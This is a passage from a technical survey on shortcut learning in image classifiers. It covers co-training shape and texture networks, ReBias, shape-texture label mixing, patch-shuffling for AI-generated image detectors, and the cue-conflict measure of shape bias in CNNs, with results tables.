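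*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) uses validation pictures that have this bias. It tests edits that target a suspected shortcut, such as replacing the background, alongside edits that should make no difference, such as flipping the picture. Its test set adds a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut. Some of the comparison methods have an advantage because their settings are chosen on separate validation data in which neither shortcut predicts the bird.

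### Models that teach each other

A model limited to one cue can also label images for another model. In *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021) trained one network on shape and another on texture, then used each network's predictions to label images for the other.

For shape, they reduced each picture to its edges. The Canny method produces a black-and-white line drawing, and the Sobel method produces a softer map that keeps some texture. Both convert the picture to grayscale first, so they also remove most colour information. For texture, they used a small BagNet with windows 10 pixels wide on CIFAR-10 and 20 pixels wide on STL-10, whose images are three times as wide as CIFAR-10's.

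The networks start with 100 labelled pictures per class and a larger set of unlabelled ones. The procedure, called co-training, has four steps:

1. Train each network on the labelled pictures.
2. Let both networks label the unlabelled pictures. For each class, take their most confident predictions in turn until these cover 5% of the unlabelled set.
3. Train both networks further on the labelled pictures and these new labels. Repeat with 5% more of the unlabelled set each time, for 20 rounds in all.
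4. Train an ordinary network from scratch on the original labels and the final set of new ones.

If the two networks disagree, a picture can enter the training set twice with different labels. The table shows the accuracy of the final network. In the first row, a single network labelled the pictures for itself.

| Networks that supplied the labels | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 64.0 | 60.5 |
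| Two ordinary networks | 65.1 | 61.2 |
| Canny and Sobel | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| Edge network and ordinary network | 73.8 | 65.7 |
| Edge network and BagNet | 74.3 | 67.3 |

(In the last two rows, the edge network uses Sobel on CIFAR-10 and Canny on STL-10.)

Jain and colleagues think the last pair did well because its two networks rely on different cues. On STL-10, the correlation between which test pictures the two networks got right was 0.21, compared with 0.55 for two ordinary networks. Networks that make different mistakes can correct each other. But most of the gain came from adding the edge network. Replacing its ordinary partner with a BagNet added only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, within the margin of error, and 1.7 on STL-10.

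The advantage also disappeared as the number of labels grew. With 1,000 labelled pictures from STL-10, an edge network and a BagNet beat two ordinary networks by 6 points. With 3,000 the difference was less than 1 point, and with 4,000 the ordinary networks were ahead, 78.9% to 77.4%.

### Co-training against colour shortcuts

Jain and colleagues then tested co-training on shortcuts. In one test, they tinted each class in the labelled part of STL-10 a different colour but left the unlabelled and test pictures unchanged. In another, networks had to tell men from women in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The labelled pictures showed 500 blond women and 500 men who were not blond, and the unlabelled ones showed equal numbers of all four combinations of sex and hair colour. A rule based only on hair colour would score 50.2% on the test set.

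The last column repeats the CelebA test with unlabelled pictures that also show only blond women and non-blond men.

| Networks that supplied the labels | Tinted STL-10 | CelebA | CelebA, biased unlabelled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 17.8 | 71.9 | 69.1 |
| One BagNet | 14.7 | 66.2 | 71.3 |
| One Canny network | 57.8 | 86.6 | 76.6 |
| Canny network and BagNet | 57.9 | 92.0 | 78.5 |

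On tinted STL-10, co-training raised the BagNet's accuracy from 13.1% to 55.3%, but the final network was no better than one that learned from the Canny network alone. The tint had made texture and colour so misleading that the BagNet contributed almost nothing useful. The final network's success came from choosing an edge network, which requires knowing or guessing that the shortcut is colour.

On CelebA, adding the BagNet raised the final accuracy by more than 5 points, even though the BagNet relied heavily on hair colour. The improvement was largest for women who were not blond, where accuracy rose from 77.3% with the Canny network alone to 86.7% with both.

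These gains depended on unlabelled pictures in which the shortcut does not hold. When the unlabelled pictures were biased too, the final accuracy fell from 92.0% to 78.5%, below the 80.9% of a Canny network trained on the labelled pictures alone. Like NURD and JTT, co-training needs exceptions to the shortcut, but they can be unlabelled.

### Keeping a model different from a biased one

Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, limit the biased model's architecture and leave the pictures intact. Their method, ReBias, trains a network $f$ to classify images while making its internal features as independent as possible from those of a network $g$ that sees only small windows. It solves

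$$\min_f \left\{ \mathcal{L}(f) + \lambda \max_g \left( \mathrm{HSIC}(f,g) - \lambda_g \mathcal{L}(g) \right) \right\},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss and $\lambda$ and $\lambda_g$ set the balance between the terms. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures statistical dependence and is zero only when the two sets of features are independent. The program updates the networks in turn. It trains $g$ to classify well and to resemble $f$, then trains $f$ to classify well while moving away from $g$.

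If both networks classify well, their features cannot and should not be completely independent, because both must carry information about the label. Bahng and colleagues therefore treat the term as a penalty to balance against accuracy. They do not want $f$ to ignore everything that $g$ uses, since small windows can also contain legitimate evidence.

The method was tested on images of handwritten digits, with a background colour assigned to each digit. A share $\rho$ of the training images had the assigned colour, while the test images had random colours. The biased network used 1 × 1 filters, so it could detect colour but not shape. RUBi and LearnedMixin are two earlier methods that use a biased model to adjust the main model's outputs or loss.

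| ρ | Ordinary training | LearnedMixin | RUBi | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 10.4 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 22.7 |
| 0.997 | 33.4 | 50.2 | 43.0 | 64.2 |
| 0.995 | 72.1 | 78.2 | 90.4 | 76.0 |
| 0.990 | 89.1 | 88.3 | 93.6 | 88.1 |

ReBias was best when exceptions were very rare, but RUBi was clearly better at the two lower values of $\rho$. At $\rho = 0.990$, ReBias did slightly worse than ordinary training. LearnedMixin overcorrected and, averaged over the four settings, got only 15.2% right on test images whose colours followed the training pattern.

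To test ReBias on photographs, Bahng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on nine broad ImageNet classes and used a BagNet with 43-pixel windows as the biased model. No test set free of texture shortcuts existed, so they sorted the pictures into clusters by texture and averaged the accuracy over all combinations of cluster and class, which gives more weight to unusual combinations. ReBias raised this average from 88.8% to 90.5%, and accuracy on ordinary test images from 90.8% to 91.9%. On ImageNet-A, a set of pictures chosen because they fool classifiers, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 29.6%.

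These gains are real but small. The problem was also small, since the ordinary network lost only 2 points when unusual textures counted for more. The gain on ordinary images was similar, which suggests that ReBias helped the network in general and did more than remove a texture shortcut.

Puli and colleagues point out the practical limit that the biased network needs very small filters, because a deep network can detect shapes even with 3 × 3 filters. With patch-shuffling, users can instead keep a standard network and change the patch size.

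### Teaching both cues at once

The methods above all treat at least one cue as suspect, but Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, treat shape and texture as equally legitimate and try to stop a network from relying on only one. They found that networks trained to favour shape fail on different classes from those trained to favour texture. A network that favoured shape recognised obelisks well but fur coats poorly, while one that favoured texture recognised brain coral but had trouble with trolleybuses, whose sides carry varied advertisements.

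Their program combines the shape of one training picture with the texture of another, for example a chimpanzee with the surface of a lemon. The label of the new picture is a mixture of both,

$$\tilde{y} = \gamma\, y_s + (1 - \gamma)\, y_t,$$

where $y_s$ is the label of the picture that supplies the shape and $y_t$ the label of the one that supplies the texture. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the value they used, the target for this picture is 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. The network trains on these pictures together with the originals.

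On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 76.9% for a ResNet-50 and from 78.6% to 79.8% for the deeper ResNet-152. Training the ResNet-152 for twice as long, which takes about as much computing, gave 79.1%. Labelling the same mixed pictures by shape alone did not improve on ordinary training for any of the three networks tested, so the gain seems to require the mixed label.

The difference was larger on altered images. The ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 17.4% on ImageNet pictures repainted in other styles, and from 17.1% to 27.4% on images with small changes designed to cause errors. However, the repainted pictures resemble those in training because the same style-transfer technique produced both. Networks trained on mixed labels also did better on sketches, which have no such overlap, scoring 28.4% against 23.8%.

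Li and colleagues did not test a dataset with a known shortcut, so their results are not directly comparable with those of NURD or JTT. Mixing textures between classes would weaken the link between a background texture and a label. But the method bases 20% of the label on texture, so the network would learn to keep using texture even if it were a pure nuisance.

### Newer methods

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 address training sets in which every picture follows the shortcut. Reweighting cannot help with these sets because they contain no exceptions to give more weight to. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) uses a version of Waterbirds with every waterbird on water and every landbird on land, and JTT is among the methods it compares.

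One solution is to create the missing exceptions to the shortcut. *BiasEdit* (2026) uses a vision-language model to list the attributes in the training pictures and detect possible shortcuts among them. It then edits pictures, following written instructions, to create examples that break the pattern, and reports that this works even when all the original pictures follow the shortcut. *BiasEdit* and *Diffusing DeBias*, which generates pictures that follow the shortcut, both replace a simple corruption with a large pretrained or generative model, which may have its own biases.

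Another solution is to use language during training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tests this on tinted CIFAR-10 images, a CelebA task with the same hair-colour shortcut that Jain and colleagues used, and Waterbirds. Its best variant improved results over its baseline by 94% for women who were not blond and by 66% for waterbirds on land. These figures are improvements over a weak baseline, not accuracies, so they cannot be compared with the 89.0% of JTT with patch-shuffling.

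Researchers still train on shuffled images, sometimes for purposes other than building a biased model. *When Semantics Regulate* (2025) uses them to train detectors of AI-generated pictures. The useful evidence in this task lies in fine detail, and what a picture shows distracts from it, so the detector itself can learn from shuffled images. Training on them improved a detector built on CLIP, a network pretrained on images with captions, but CNNs and other transformer-based detectors got worse or failed to learn at all.

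*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared methods on three datasets. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert X-rays when the patient's sex was a shortcut. The most consistent results came from rebalancing the training data and also penalising any statistical dependence between the features for the disease and those for the nuisance. The original NURD similarly combines reweighting with a penalty. But the rebalancing in this benchmark requires knowing the nuisance for each patient. Hospitals record a patient's sex, so that is easy here, but it is much harder when nobody has noticed the shortcut.

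## Why the choice of transformation depends on the task

Patch-shuffling works for training a biased model on Waterbirds because the legitimate evidence is mostly shape and the shortcut is mostly texture. In other tasks, the evidence may be texture or the shortcut may be shape, so shuffling could leave the evidence intact or destroy the shortcut.

The transformation should therefore corrupt the features that the task legitimately depends on and keep those that might be shortcuts. The table applies this rule to four tasks, with one possible shortcut for each.

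| Task | Legitimate evidence | Possible shortcut | Transformation for the biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an enlarged heart in an X-ray | Size and outline of the heart | Grain or contrast typical of one hospital | Shuffling, or masking the heart |
| Classifying stained tissue | Colour and texture of the cells | A pen mark or dark border on the slide | Grayscale and blurring |
| Classifying land cover from above | Texture of fields, forest or housing | A tint from the camera or the season | Blurring |
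| Telling bird species apart | Colour of the plumage | Texture of the background | Grayscale and shuffling |

Patch shuffling suits heart X-rays because the label depends on a large shape, which shuffling breaks up. But shuffling keeps every pixel, and a larger heart has more bright pixels, so some evidence of its size remains at any patch size. Masking the heart removes that evidence too, which may be why masking did slightly better than shuffling on the chest X-rays.

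Pathologists stain tissue so that different parts of the cells take on different colours. A shuffled image keeps these colours and the fine pattern of the cells, so the biased model could still classify the tissue from valid evidence. Turning the image grey and blurring it removes much more of that evidence but leaves a shortcut such as a pen mark visible. Stains also vary in shade between laboratories. If that shade is the shortcut, removing colour removes both the shortcut and valid evidence, so testing for it requires a record of which laboratory each slide came from.

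Shuffling an image's squares affects land-cover classification even less, because the labels describe surfaces, and a ploughed field still looks like a ploughed field when its squares are rearranged. Blurring removes the furrows but keeps the colour, which may be partly legitimate evidence, since forest is greener than sand.

Bird species with similar outlines often differ in colour. Converting an image to grayscale removes the colour but keeps the shape of the bill and the pattern of light and dark feathers. Shuffling the grayscale image breaks up much of that shape and pattern but keeps the background texture.

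Researchers who train the main model itself on damaged images, without a biased model, must reverse the rule and choose damage that destroys the shortcut but keeps the evidence.

### Photographs, medical images and views from above

Burgert and colleagues compared how much networks rely on shape, texture and colour in three domains: everyday photographs, medical images, and satellite and aerial images. They trained a ResNet-50 on each of five datasets per domain. They then cut the test images into finer and finer grids and shuffled the pieces, converted the images to greyscale, or smoothed away texture with a bilateral filter. This filter replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours that gives more weight to similar colours, so it smooths the grain of a surface without mixing colours across a sharp edge.

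The datasets differ in their number of classes and in how accurate the networks were to begin with, so the study rescales every result:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{damaged}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{chance}}},$$

where $A_{\text{chance}}$ is 1 divided by the number of classes. With ten classes, a network that falls from 90% to 50% has a relative accuracy of (50 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.5.

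| Domain | Shuffling | Smoothing of texture | Grayscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | Largest drop of the three domains | Very small drop | Small drop |
| Medical images | Smaller drop than for photographs | Moderate drop for colon tissue and blood cells, little for retinas and skin | Large drop for most datasets |
| Satellite and aerial images | Smaller drop than for photographs | Large drop for all five datasets | Clear drop |

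These differences fit the tasks. Dermatologists and pathologists often have to interpret colour, and many land-cover classes, such as fields and residential areas, are repeating patterns. One of the medical datasets contains chest X-rays, which are already grey, so converting them to grayscale could not affect the result. The average for medical images therefore understates how much the other four datasets depend on colour.

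Some of the gap between domains may come from how the networks were trained. The main comparison used networks pretrained on ImageNet for photographs, except for ImageNet itself, and networks trained from scratch for medical and satellite images. When Burgert and colleagues reversed this setup, photograph networks trained from scratch depended more on texture and colour than the pretrained ones. Pretrained satellite networks lost up to 7% more from shuffling, and up to 20% less from removing texture or colour, than those trained from scratch. The general pattern remained, but the differences between domains became smaller.

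The three kinds of damage also differ in strength. On ImageNet photographs, the bilateral filter left a texture score of 0.521, while shuffling at a grid size of 6 cut the shape score to 0.176. A network may therefore lose little accuracy under the filter because the filter is mild. Comparing the same filter across domains avoids this problem, but only if the filter removes a similar share of the texture from each kind of image. Burgert and colleagues measured that share only on photographs. Their alternative transformations (patch rotation, Gaussian blur and channel swapping) gave mostly the same pattern, which makes the comparison more reliable.

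Two of the medical results come from weak networks. The retina network classified only 57.5% of intact images correctly. The skin network classified 79.1% of images correctly but averaged only 54.4% across classes, so it did much better on common classes than on rare ones. When classes are this uneven, a network that always guesses the most common one can score far above the chance level in the formula, which makes relative accuracy harder to interpret.

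Classes within one dataset can differ too. Burgert and colleagues measured relative accuracy for each of the thousand ImageNet classes and found that shuffling with a grid size of 6 lowered it more than smoothing did in 88.0% of them. Zebras, stone walls, corn and spider's webs were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape. A corruption suited to most ImageNet classes could therefore leave these easy to recognise.

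All these results show which cues networks use, but not whether they should use them. A tissue classifier that fails on grey slides may have learned what the stain shows about the tissue or only the shade typical of one laboratory, and its accuracy would drop by the same amount in either case.

Many methods push networks towards shape in the hope of making them more robust. In a 2022 study of skin-lesion classification cited by Burgert and colleagues, Adriano Lucieri and colleagues caution that this can be counterproductive in medical imaging, where the combination of cues is essential. A common checklist for melanoma includes uneven colour as well as asymmetry and an irregular border, so a classifier trained to ignore colour would lose one of the signs that doctors look for.

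### How much each cue reveals about an object

Ge and colleagues measured how well each cue alone identifies an object. They cut the object out of its background and made three versions: the joined grey patches for texture, the phase-scrambled image for colour, and a map of estimated depth within the object's outline for shape. They trained a separate ResNet-18 on each version, with about 800 images per class.

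They did this for three sets of ImageNet classes: 12 that seemed to them to be defined by shape, 14 by texture and 17 by colour. They also showed the reduced images to 109 people, mostly students and machine learning researchers, in an online questionnaire. Each participant saw a reduced image with two intact examples of every class, and chose a class. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

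| Classes chosen for | Guessing | Networks: shape | Texture | Colour | People: shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 8 | 90 | 84 | 71 | 90.0 | 49.0 | 16.8 |
| Texture | 7 | 64 | 81 | 65 | 33.1 | 40.0 | 11.1 |
| Colour | 6 | 70 | 73 | 82 | 32.3 | 19.7 | 46.5 |

In every set, both networks and people did best with the expected cue. The similar performance that Ge and colleagues describe extends only to which cue worked best. On the classes chosen for shape, networks scored 71% from colour alone and people scored 16.8%. Practice may explain much of this gap, since the networks learned from hundreds of reduced images per class and the people were given only intact examples.

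The human result for texture is also uncertain. The experiment had 3,270 trials, or about 360 for each of the nine combinations if they were spread evenly. With that many trials, the gap between 40.0% and 33.1% is about twice its standard error, and it is even less certain if answers from the same person are correlated.

A bigger limitation is that Ge and colleagues picked the classes by hand. They expected shape to identify the first 12 classes, so its success there confirms their intuition but is weak evidence about ImageNet as a whole. Different classes would have given different percentages, and perhaps a different order.

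The networks' lower scores are more useful for choosing a corruption. Even from the least informative cue, the networks identified 64% of objects, compared with about 7% by guessing. Destroying the main cue therefore still leaves evidence of an object's class. On the classes chosen for texture, for example, a biased model could still identify most objects from their shape. It would rely on the shortcut only if the shortcut was easier to learn or predicted the label better, so it is safer to combine transformations.

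To rank the cues in other datasets, Ge and colleagues joined the three networks. Each one turns its reduced image into a list of features, $V_s$ for shape, $V_t$ for texture and $V_c$ for colour. A small network then combines the lists to give each class $k$ a probability $p^k$. The contribution of shape is

$$S_s^k = \max\left(0,\; \sum \frac{\partial p^k}{\partial V_s}\, V_s\right),$$

where the derivative measures how strongly the probability responds to each feature. The sum is large when the features that matter to the class are also strongly present in the image. Texture and colour have the same formula, and averaging over images gives a ranking for a class or a whole dataset. On the hand-picked sets, texture supplied 65% of the total where it was expected to lead, and colour supplied 70%.

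By this measure, colour contributed most on CUB-200, whose birds all have similar outlines and a feathery texture. The birds in Waterbirds come from the same photographs, but the task is only to separate waterbirds from landbirds. Webbed feet and wing shape are good evidence for that but do little to separate one species of gull from another, so the right corruption depends on the labels even when the bird photographs are the same.

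In the vehicle dataset iLab-20M, shape, texture and colour contributed almost equally on average, but the main cue varied by class. It was shape for boats and colour for military vehicles.

### When every cue reveals the label

Zeng and colleagues studied the task of identifying which of three web collections an image came from. Almost every cue predicts the label in this task. The table shows the accuracy of networks trained and tested on each kind of altered image, with a million training images from each collection.

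| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intact images | 82.0% |
| 16-pixel patches, shuffled differently in each image | 80.2% |
| Fine detail only, in grey | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Map of estimated depth | 73.1% |
| Coarse structure only, in grey | 70.4% |
| One-sentence description written by a model | 63.8% |
| Pixels shuffled differently in each image | 52.2% |
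| Mean colour | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

Outlines alone gave 73.2% accuracy, so shape helps identify which collection an image came from. Yet shuffling 16-pixel patches, which disrupts shape, lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. The collections differ in both shape and texture, so a network that loses one cue can use the other. When a retrained network does well without a cue, the rest of the image is enough for the task, but the missing cue may still be informative.

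Shuffling individual pixels had a much larger effect than shuffling patches, so much of the information in the shuffled patches comes from their local structure. Accuracy after retraining also depends partly on how well a particular network can use the information that remains. A ResNet-34 reached 60.8% on pixel-shuffled images, compared with 52.2% for the first network, although it was no better on intact images. The lower figure therefore understates how much of the information in the pixel colours a network can use.

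No cue is a shortcut if the task is only to identify which collection an image belongs to. But if the aim is to learn whether the collections show different things, file compression and image resolution are nuisances, because they could reveal the source regardless of what the picture shows. To reduce such traces, Zeng and colleagues passed each image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a small code and then reconstructs it. Accuracy at identifying the collection fell only to 77.4%, which suggests that the collections differ in content.

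### Detecting AI-generated images

A detector of AI-generated images has to tell real images from generated ones, whatever they show. Much of the evidence is in fine texture, where generators leave traces, for example when they enlarge a small internal image to full size. Scene content becomes a shortcut if the real and generated training images show different things. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) demonstrates this with a detector trained on photos of cats and generated images of dogs. Its accuracy dropped sharply on photos of dogs and generated images of cats.

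Content can also interfere with detection when the real and generated images show the same kind of scene. In *Breaking Semantic Artifacts for Generalized AI-generated Image Detection*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained one ResNet-50 on real and generated images of bedrooms and another on real and generated images of churches. They then repeated the experiment with shuffled patches in both training and testing.

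| Training scenes | Test scenes | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | Bedrooms | 99.99% | 100.0% |
| Bedrooms | Churches | 50.00% | 51.18% |
| Churches | Churches | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Churches | Bedrooms | 50.00% | 94.15% |

The detectors trained on intact images classified every picture of an unfamiliar scene as real, because their scores fell far below the usual threshold of 50%. But they still gave generated pictures higher scores than real ones in nearly all cases. With a threshold of 0.001%, the bedroom detector classified 85.43% of church pictures correctly when trained on intact images and 97.01% when trained on shuffled ones. Shuffling helped in both directions, but it made the usual threshold work in only one. A user would not know the best threshold for a new scene in advance.

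Some of the remaining problem may come from details that shuffling keeps. Zheng and colleagues found that real datasets have their own patterns of fine noise, which generators trained on them can reproduce. They suggest that some of these patterns come from cropping or resizing the images. Such patterns can fit inside a single patch, so shuffling the patches would not remove them.

*PatchCraft* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2023) breaks up the image differently. It cuts 192 random patches, each 32 pixels wide, and measures how much neighbouring pixels differ within each one. It joins the 64 patches with the richest texture into one image and the 64 with the plainest into another. The detector then filters both images to keep only fine detail and compares them. The researchers reasoned that a camera leaves similar traces in both kinds of area, while a generator has more difficulty imitating rich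 texture.

They trained the detector on images from ProGAN, an early generator, and tested it on 17 generators, including ProGAN itself. Average accuracy was about 73% with whole images, 87.10% with randomly chosen patches, and 89.85% when the detector compared rich patches with plain ones. All three versions included the filters for fine detail, so filtering alone did not stop the detector from relying on the scene. Most of the improvement came from breaking up the image, and sorting the patches into rich and plain added less than 3 points.

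The seams between patches helped this detector. When Zhong and colleagues kept the filters from crossing them, average accuracy fell by about 3 points. The patches are sorted by texture, so the change from one to the next carries information that a random shuffle would remove.

PatchCraft did poorly on some generators. It classified 70.17% of images correctly in the test for CycleGAN, which alters real photographs, for instance by turning a horse into a zebra. UnivFD, a detector that uses CLIP features of the whole image, scored 98.33% on the same test. Fine texture is also easy to damage. Light JPEG compression lowered PatchCraft's average accuracy from 89.85% to 72.48%.

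Using both intact and shuffled images may address these weaknesses. Gye, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *SFLD*, started from UnivFD, which had no bedrooms in its training data and classified most generated bedrooms as real. They trained one classifier on intact images, one on images shuffled in 56-pixel patches and one on images shuffled in 28-pixel patches, then averaged their scores. Across 16 test sets, average accuracy rose from UnivFD's 85.89% to 93.30%. The combined classifier correctly identified 90.6% of generated images, up from 73.4%, and 96.0% of real images, down from 98.4%.

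Gye and colleagues also built test sets in which every generated image closely matches a real one, so the scene doesn't help tell them apart. They measured average precision, which is high when generated images get higher scores than real ones and doesn't depend on choosing a single threshold.

| Classifier | Images from a GAN | Images from a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Intact images (UnivFD) | 58.09 | 74.38 |
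| 28-pixel patches | 73.56 | 65.52 |
| All three combined | 73.82 | 72.05 |

Shuffling helped with images from GANs but hurt with images from diffusion models, another family of image generator. Content could not act as a shortcut for either family, so shuffling must have removed some legitimate evidence from the diffusion images. Gye and colleagues show a few examples of such evidence in another test set, where generated animals had convincing fur but misshapen ears or eyes. The classifier for intact images caught these examples, but the one for shuffled images missed them.

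Whether shuffling helps also depends on the network. In *When Semantics Regulate*, only the CLIP-based detector improved, from 81.72% to 90.12%. The paper attributes this to CLIP's pretraining, which gives it an organised representation of content that survives the shuffle. Other networks would have to learn both the content and the generator's traces from the shuffled images. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Zheng and colleagues' ResNet-50 learned well from shuffled images.

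The evidence on patch size is inconsistent. For the larger of two CLIP networks in *When Semantics Regulate*, 16-pixel patches gave a mean accuracy of 90.39%, about 9 points higher than with 8-pixel patches and 10 higher than with 32-pixel ones. For the smaller network, 14 pixels was best at 85.73%, 32 pixels gave 84.02%, and 16 pixels was worst at 77.69%. If the balance between content and texture explained these results, going from 14 to 16 pixels should not lower accuracy by 8 points. The paper suggests that small patches fail to remove the content and large ones destroy the fine traces, which seems backwards because smaller patches break up more of both. *NS-Net* (2025) found only small differences between patch sizes, with 32 pixels slightly ahead.

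Other methods reduce the influence of content without shuffling. *PatchHead* (2026) describes work that pairs real and generated training images with the same content, so that content no longer predicts the label. This works like reweighting the data, but requires making the matching images. *NS-Net* removes content information from CLIP's features, although it also selects patches from the image, much as PatchCraft does. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) likewise suppresses the directions in a pretrained network's features that mostly represent content.

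A detector can still rely on the wrong evidence after the influence of content is removed. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) tested detectors on photographs in which a generator had filled in only one region, and found that they responded to how the whole image had been processed rather than to the generated region. Such processing leaves fine traces everywhere, so a detector could learn them from shuffled patches too. According to *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), all the main kinds of detector still perform worse on images from generators that were not in their training data.

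### How to choose a transformation and a patch size

The following procedure applies the rule to a new task.

1. List the features that would justify the label in every setting, and the ones that might be shortcuts.
2. Decide which model will train on the damaged images. A biased model needs the shortcut, and a main model needs the evidence.
3. Look for a difference between the evidence and the shortcut. If they differ in colour, use grayscale or mean colour. If they differ in size, try shuffling, blurring or noise, and if they differ in position, use a mask. If they don't differ in any of these ways, record the nuisance for each image or collect new data.
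4. For shuffling, measure both in pixels at the resolution that the network receives. Patches for a biased model should be smaller than the parts that identify the object and larger than the repeating pattern of the shortcut. If a bird's wing is 40 pixels wide and the ripples behind it repeat every 10 pixels, 14 and 28 pixels are reasonable sizes to try. For a detector of generated images, patches should be smaller than the recognisable parts of the scene and larger than the generator's traces.
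5. Train one network to predict the label from damaged images in which the shortcut is equally common in every class. For a biased model, its accuracy should be close to chance. Train another to predict the shortcut, which should still be easy. If both networks do well, try smaller patches or add a second transformation.
6. Compare the remaining options by the accuracy of the final model on validation images in which the shortcut fails.

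The first step always needs prior knowledge. Training data can show that colour predicts a diagnosis, but not whether it will still do so at another hospital. A pathologist may know which colours come from the disease, and a technician which come from the stain. The third and fourth steps need less certainty, because users can try several transformations and patch sizes and discard those that fail.

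The last two steps need either images in which somebody has identified the shortcut or a test set from a place where the shortcut no longer predicts the class. They can test only for shortcuts that somebody already suspects. For example, validation images balanced by background would not reveal that a bird classifier relies on a photographer's watermark.

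## Measuring whether trained classifiers rely on shape or texture

Researchers have two main ways to measure whether a trained classifier uses shape or texture. They can show it cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, and see which class it chooses. Or they can remove one cue and measure how much accuracy falls. For CNNs trained on ImageNet, the two methods have led to opposite conclusions, partly because they measure different things and partly because of how researchers altered the images.

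### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first compared CNNs with people on black silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture. The CNNs did much worse, but this could be just because the images looked very different from the photographs in the training set. The researchers therefore made images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.

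The study used 160 pictures of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 classes such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures, three per class. The texture pictures were usually close-ups of skin or fur for animals, and many copies side by side for manufactured objects, such as rows of bottles. The study included only pictures that all four of its CNNs classified correctly.

Style transfer then combined each object picture with a texture picture. This technique adjusts a new image until the features that a CNN detects at each place resemble those of the object picture, and the overall correlations between features resemble those of the texture picture. The result might be a cat with elephant skin. The full set has 1,280 images, five for each of the 256 pairings of shape and texture. Shape and texture belong to the same class in 80 images and conflict in the other 1,200.

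Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture. If $n_s$ is the number of images labelled by shape and $n_t$ the number labelled by texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

Images that receive any other label do not count.

| Observer | Shape bias |
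|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

ResNet-50 classified an image of a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant with 63.9% probability, and none of its top three predictions was a cat.

In control experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, people told to ignore the texture answered almost exactly like those given neutral instructions. People told to ignore the shape still showed a substantial shape bias, so they apparently could not help seeing the shape. In another control, the researchers filled silhouettes with textures instead of using style transfer. People again favoured shape, but the CNNs' preference for texture was weaker, so the strength of that preference depends partly on how the images combine the two cues.

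The researchers also repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The architecture can therefore learn to rely on shape, so the preference for texture must come largely from the training data.

The paper's full title adds that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness, but the evidence for this is weaker. The table combines the paper's results with shape-bias scores that Kim and colleagues later measured for the last two networks. Corruption error is an average over 15 kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur and fog, and lower is better.

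| Training pictures for ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Repainted | 81% | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both | 37% | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 23% | 76.7% | 73.8 |

The network with by far the highest shape bias had the lowest accuracy and the highest corruption error, though it did better on most of a second set of distortions. The only network that beat the ordinarily trained one on ImageNet had almost the same shape bias. Training on repainted pictures can evidently help, but the shape-bias score does not explain the improvement.

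### Training data and augmentation as causes

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether shape is harder for CNNs to learn than texture. They trained networks on images with conflicting cues, using either the shape or the texture as the correct label. The fairest comparison used Navon figures, in which small copies of one letter form a different large letter, such as an H made of small Ts. The large letter is the shape and the small ones are the texture, so the two tasks differ only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 both learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and less training for the large letters.

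Random cropping, a standard step in ImageNet training, is one cause of the preference for texture. The program cuts out a random part of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it to full size. A small crop of a dog may contain plenty of fur but none of its outline. When Hermann and colleagues cropped the centre of each picture instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

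They then changed the colours of the training images, blurred the images and added noise. Each row of the table adds one change to those in the rows above. The second, third and fourth columns show how ResNet-50 labelled the cue-conflict images, and the last shows its accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of ImageNet classes.

| Training | By shape | By texture | Neither | Shape bias | ImageNet | Sketches |
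|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 11.7 | 48.4 | 39.9 | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| + colour distortion | 15.3 | 44.2 | 40.5 | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| + blur | 17.2 | 38.8 | 44.0 | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| + noise | 20.1 | 35.5 | 44.4 | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
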